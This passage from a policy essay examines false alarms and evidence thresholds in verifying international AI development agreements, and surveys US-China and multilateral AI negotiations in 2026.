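Recent proposals discuss the problem but rarely quantify it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate the feasibility and development time of many mechanisms. They write that identifying what a chip is computing from measurements such as power use is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to hide it. Their executive summary does not set an acceptable false alarm rate.

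Baker and colleagues list innocent reasons why repeating an AI model's computation might give a different answer, such as random choices in the software, rounding and the way a system groups requests. Each has a fairly simple remedy, such as recording the random choices. They also cite studies that found roughly 1 to 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, a site with 100,000 chips would have between 0.07 and 2.2 such errors a month. Repeating a computation that gave a discrepancy should eliminate most of these false alarms.

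People can raise false alarms too. Baker and colleagues point out that rewarding whistleblowers could encourage them to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report. But they do not specify how much evidence should trigger each of their five responses to ambiguous findings, or how often a complying state should expect to face each one.

Cankaya treats false alarms as a problem for the whole agreement. Engineers would have to test the system to find out which false positives are typical and what causes them, and the parties would have to agree on a procedure for deciding whether each anomaly came from error or malice. Cankaya asks readers to suggest one and leaves the definition of "investigation" outside the paper's scope.

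Under the paper's rules, a mismatch in a repeated computation leads to an investigation, but a state that cannot produce a requested record fails the check outright. The second rule stops a violator from passing the check by deleting the evidence. However, a failed storage device at a complying site could also count as a violation unless the parties agree on required backups and an allowance for lost records.

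Harack and colleagues discuss how certain a verifier must be, and note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. They think states could adjust the level of certainty quite finely by making individual checks more or less intensive. They leave the level to political negotiation and don't suggest a figure or a method for combining the results of the checks. Their mechanisms would produce evidence that the kinds of fusion rule discussed here could combine, but negotiators would still have to choose the rule.

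Joint testing could provide some of the missing numbers before a real accusation. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks a similar group for AI would have to work much faster, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

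In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, several of whom are from China, also call for verification research that both countries can trust. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that a verifier can check through human oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure monitoring. They say that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will require further research and testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

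### Negotiations in 2026

Governments began discussing AI risks more actively in the second half of 2026, but the reported agreements have not included a system for verifying limits on AI. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could house a technical secretariat, but the call does not settle what powers the body would have.

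The United States and China agreed in the same month to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue would also include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, the two presidents agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

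The incident channel could carry the first, confidential questions about an alarm, but its announced purpose is narrower. Bessent said it should let either side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, so it depends on each country reporting its own problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
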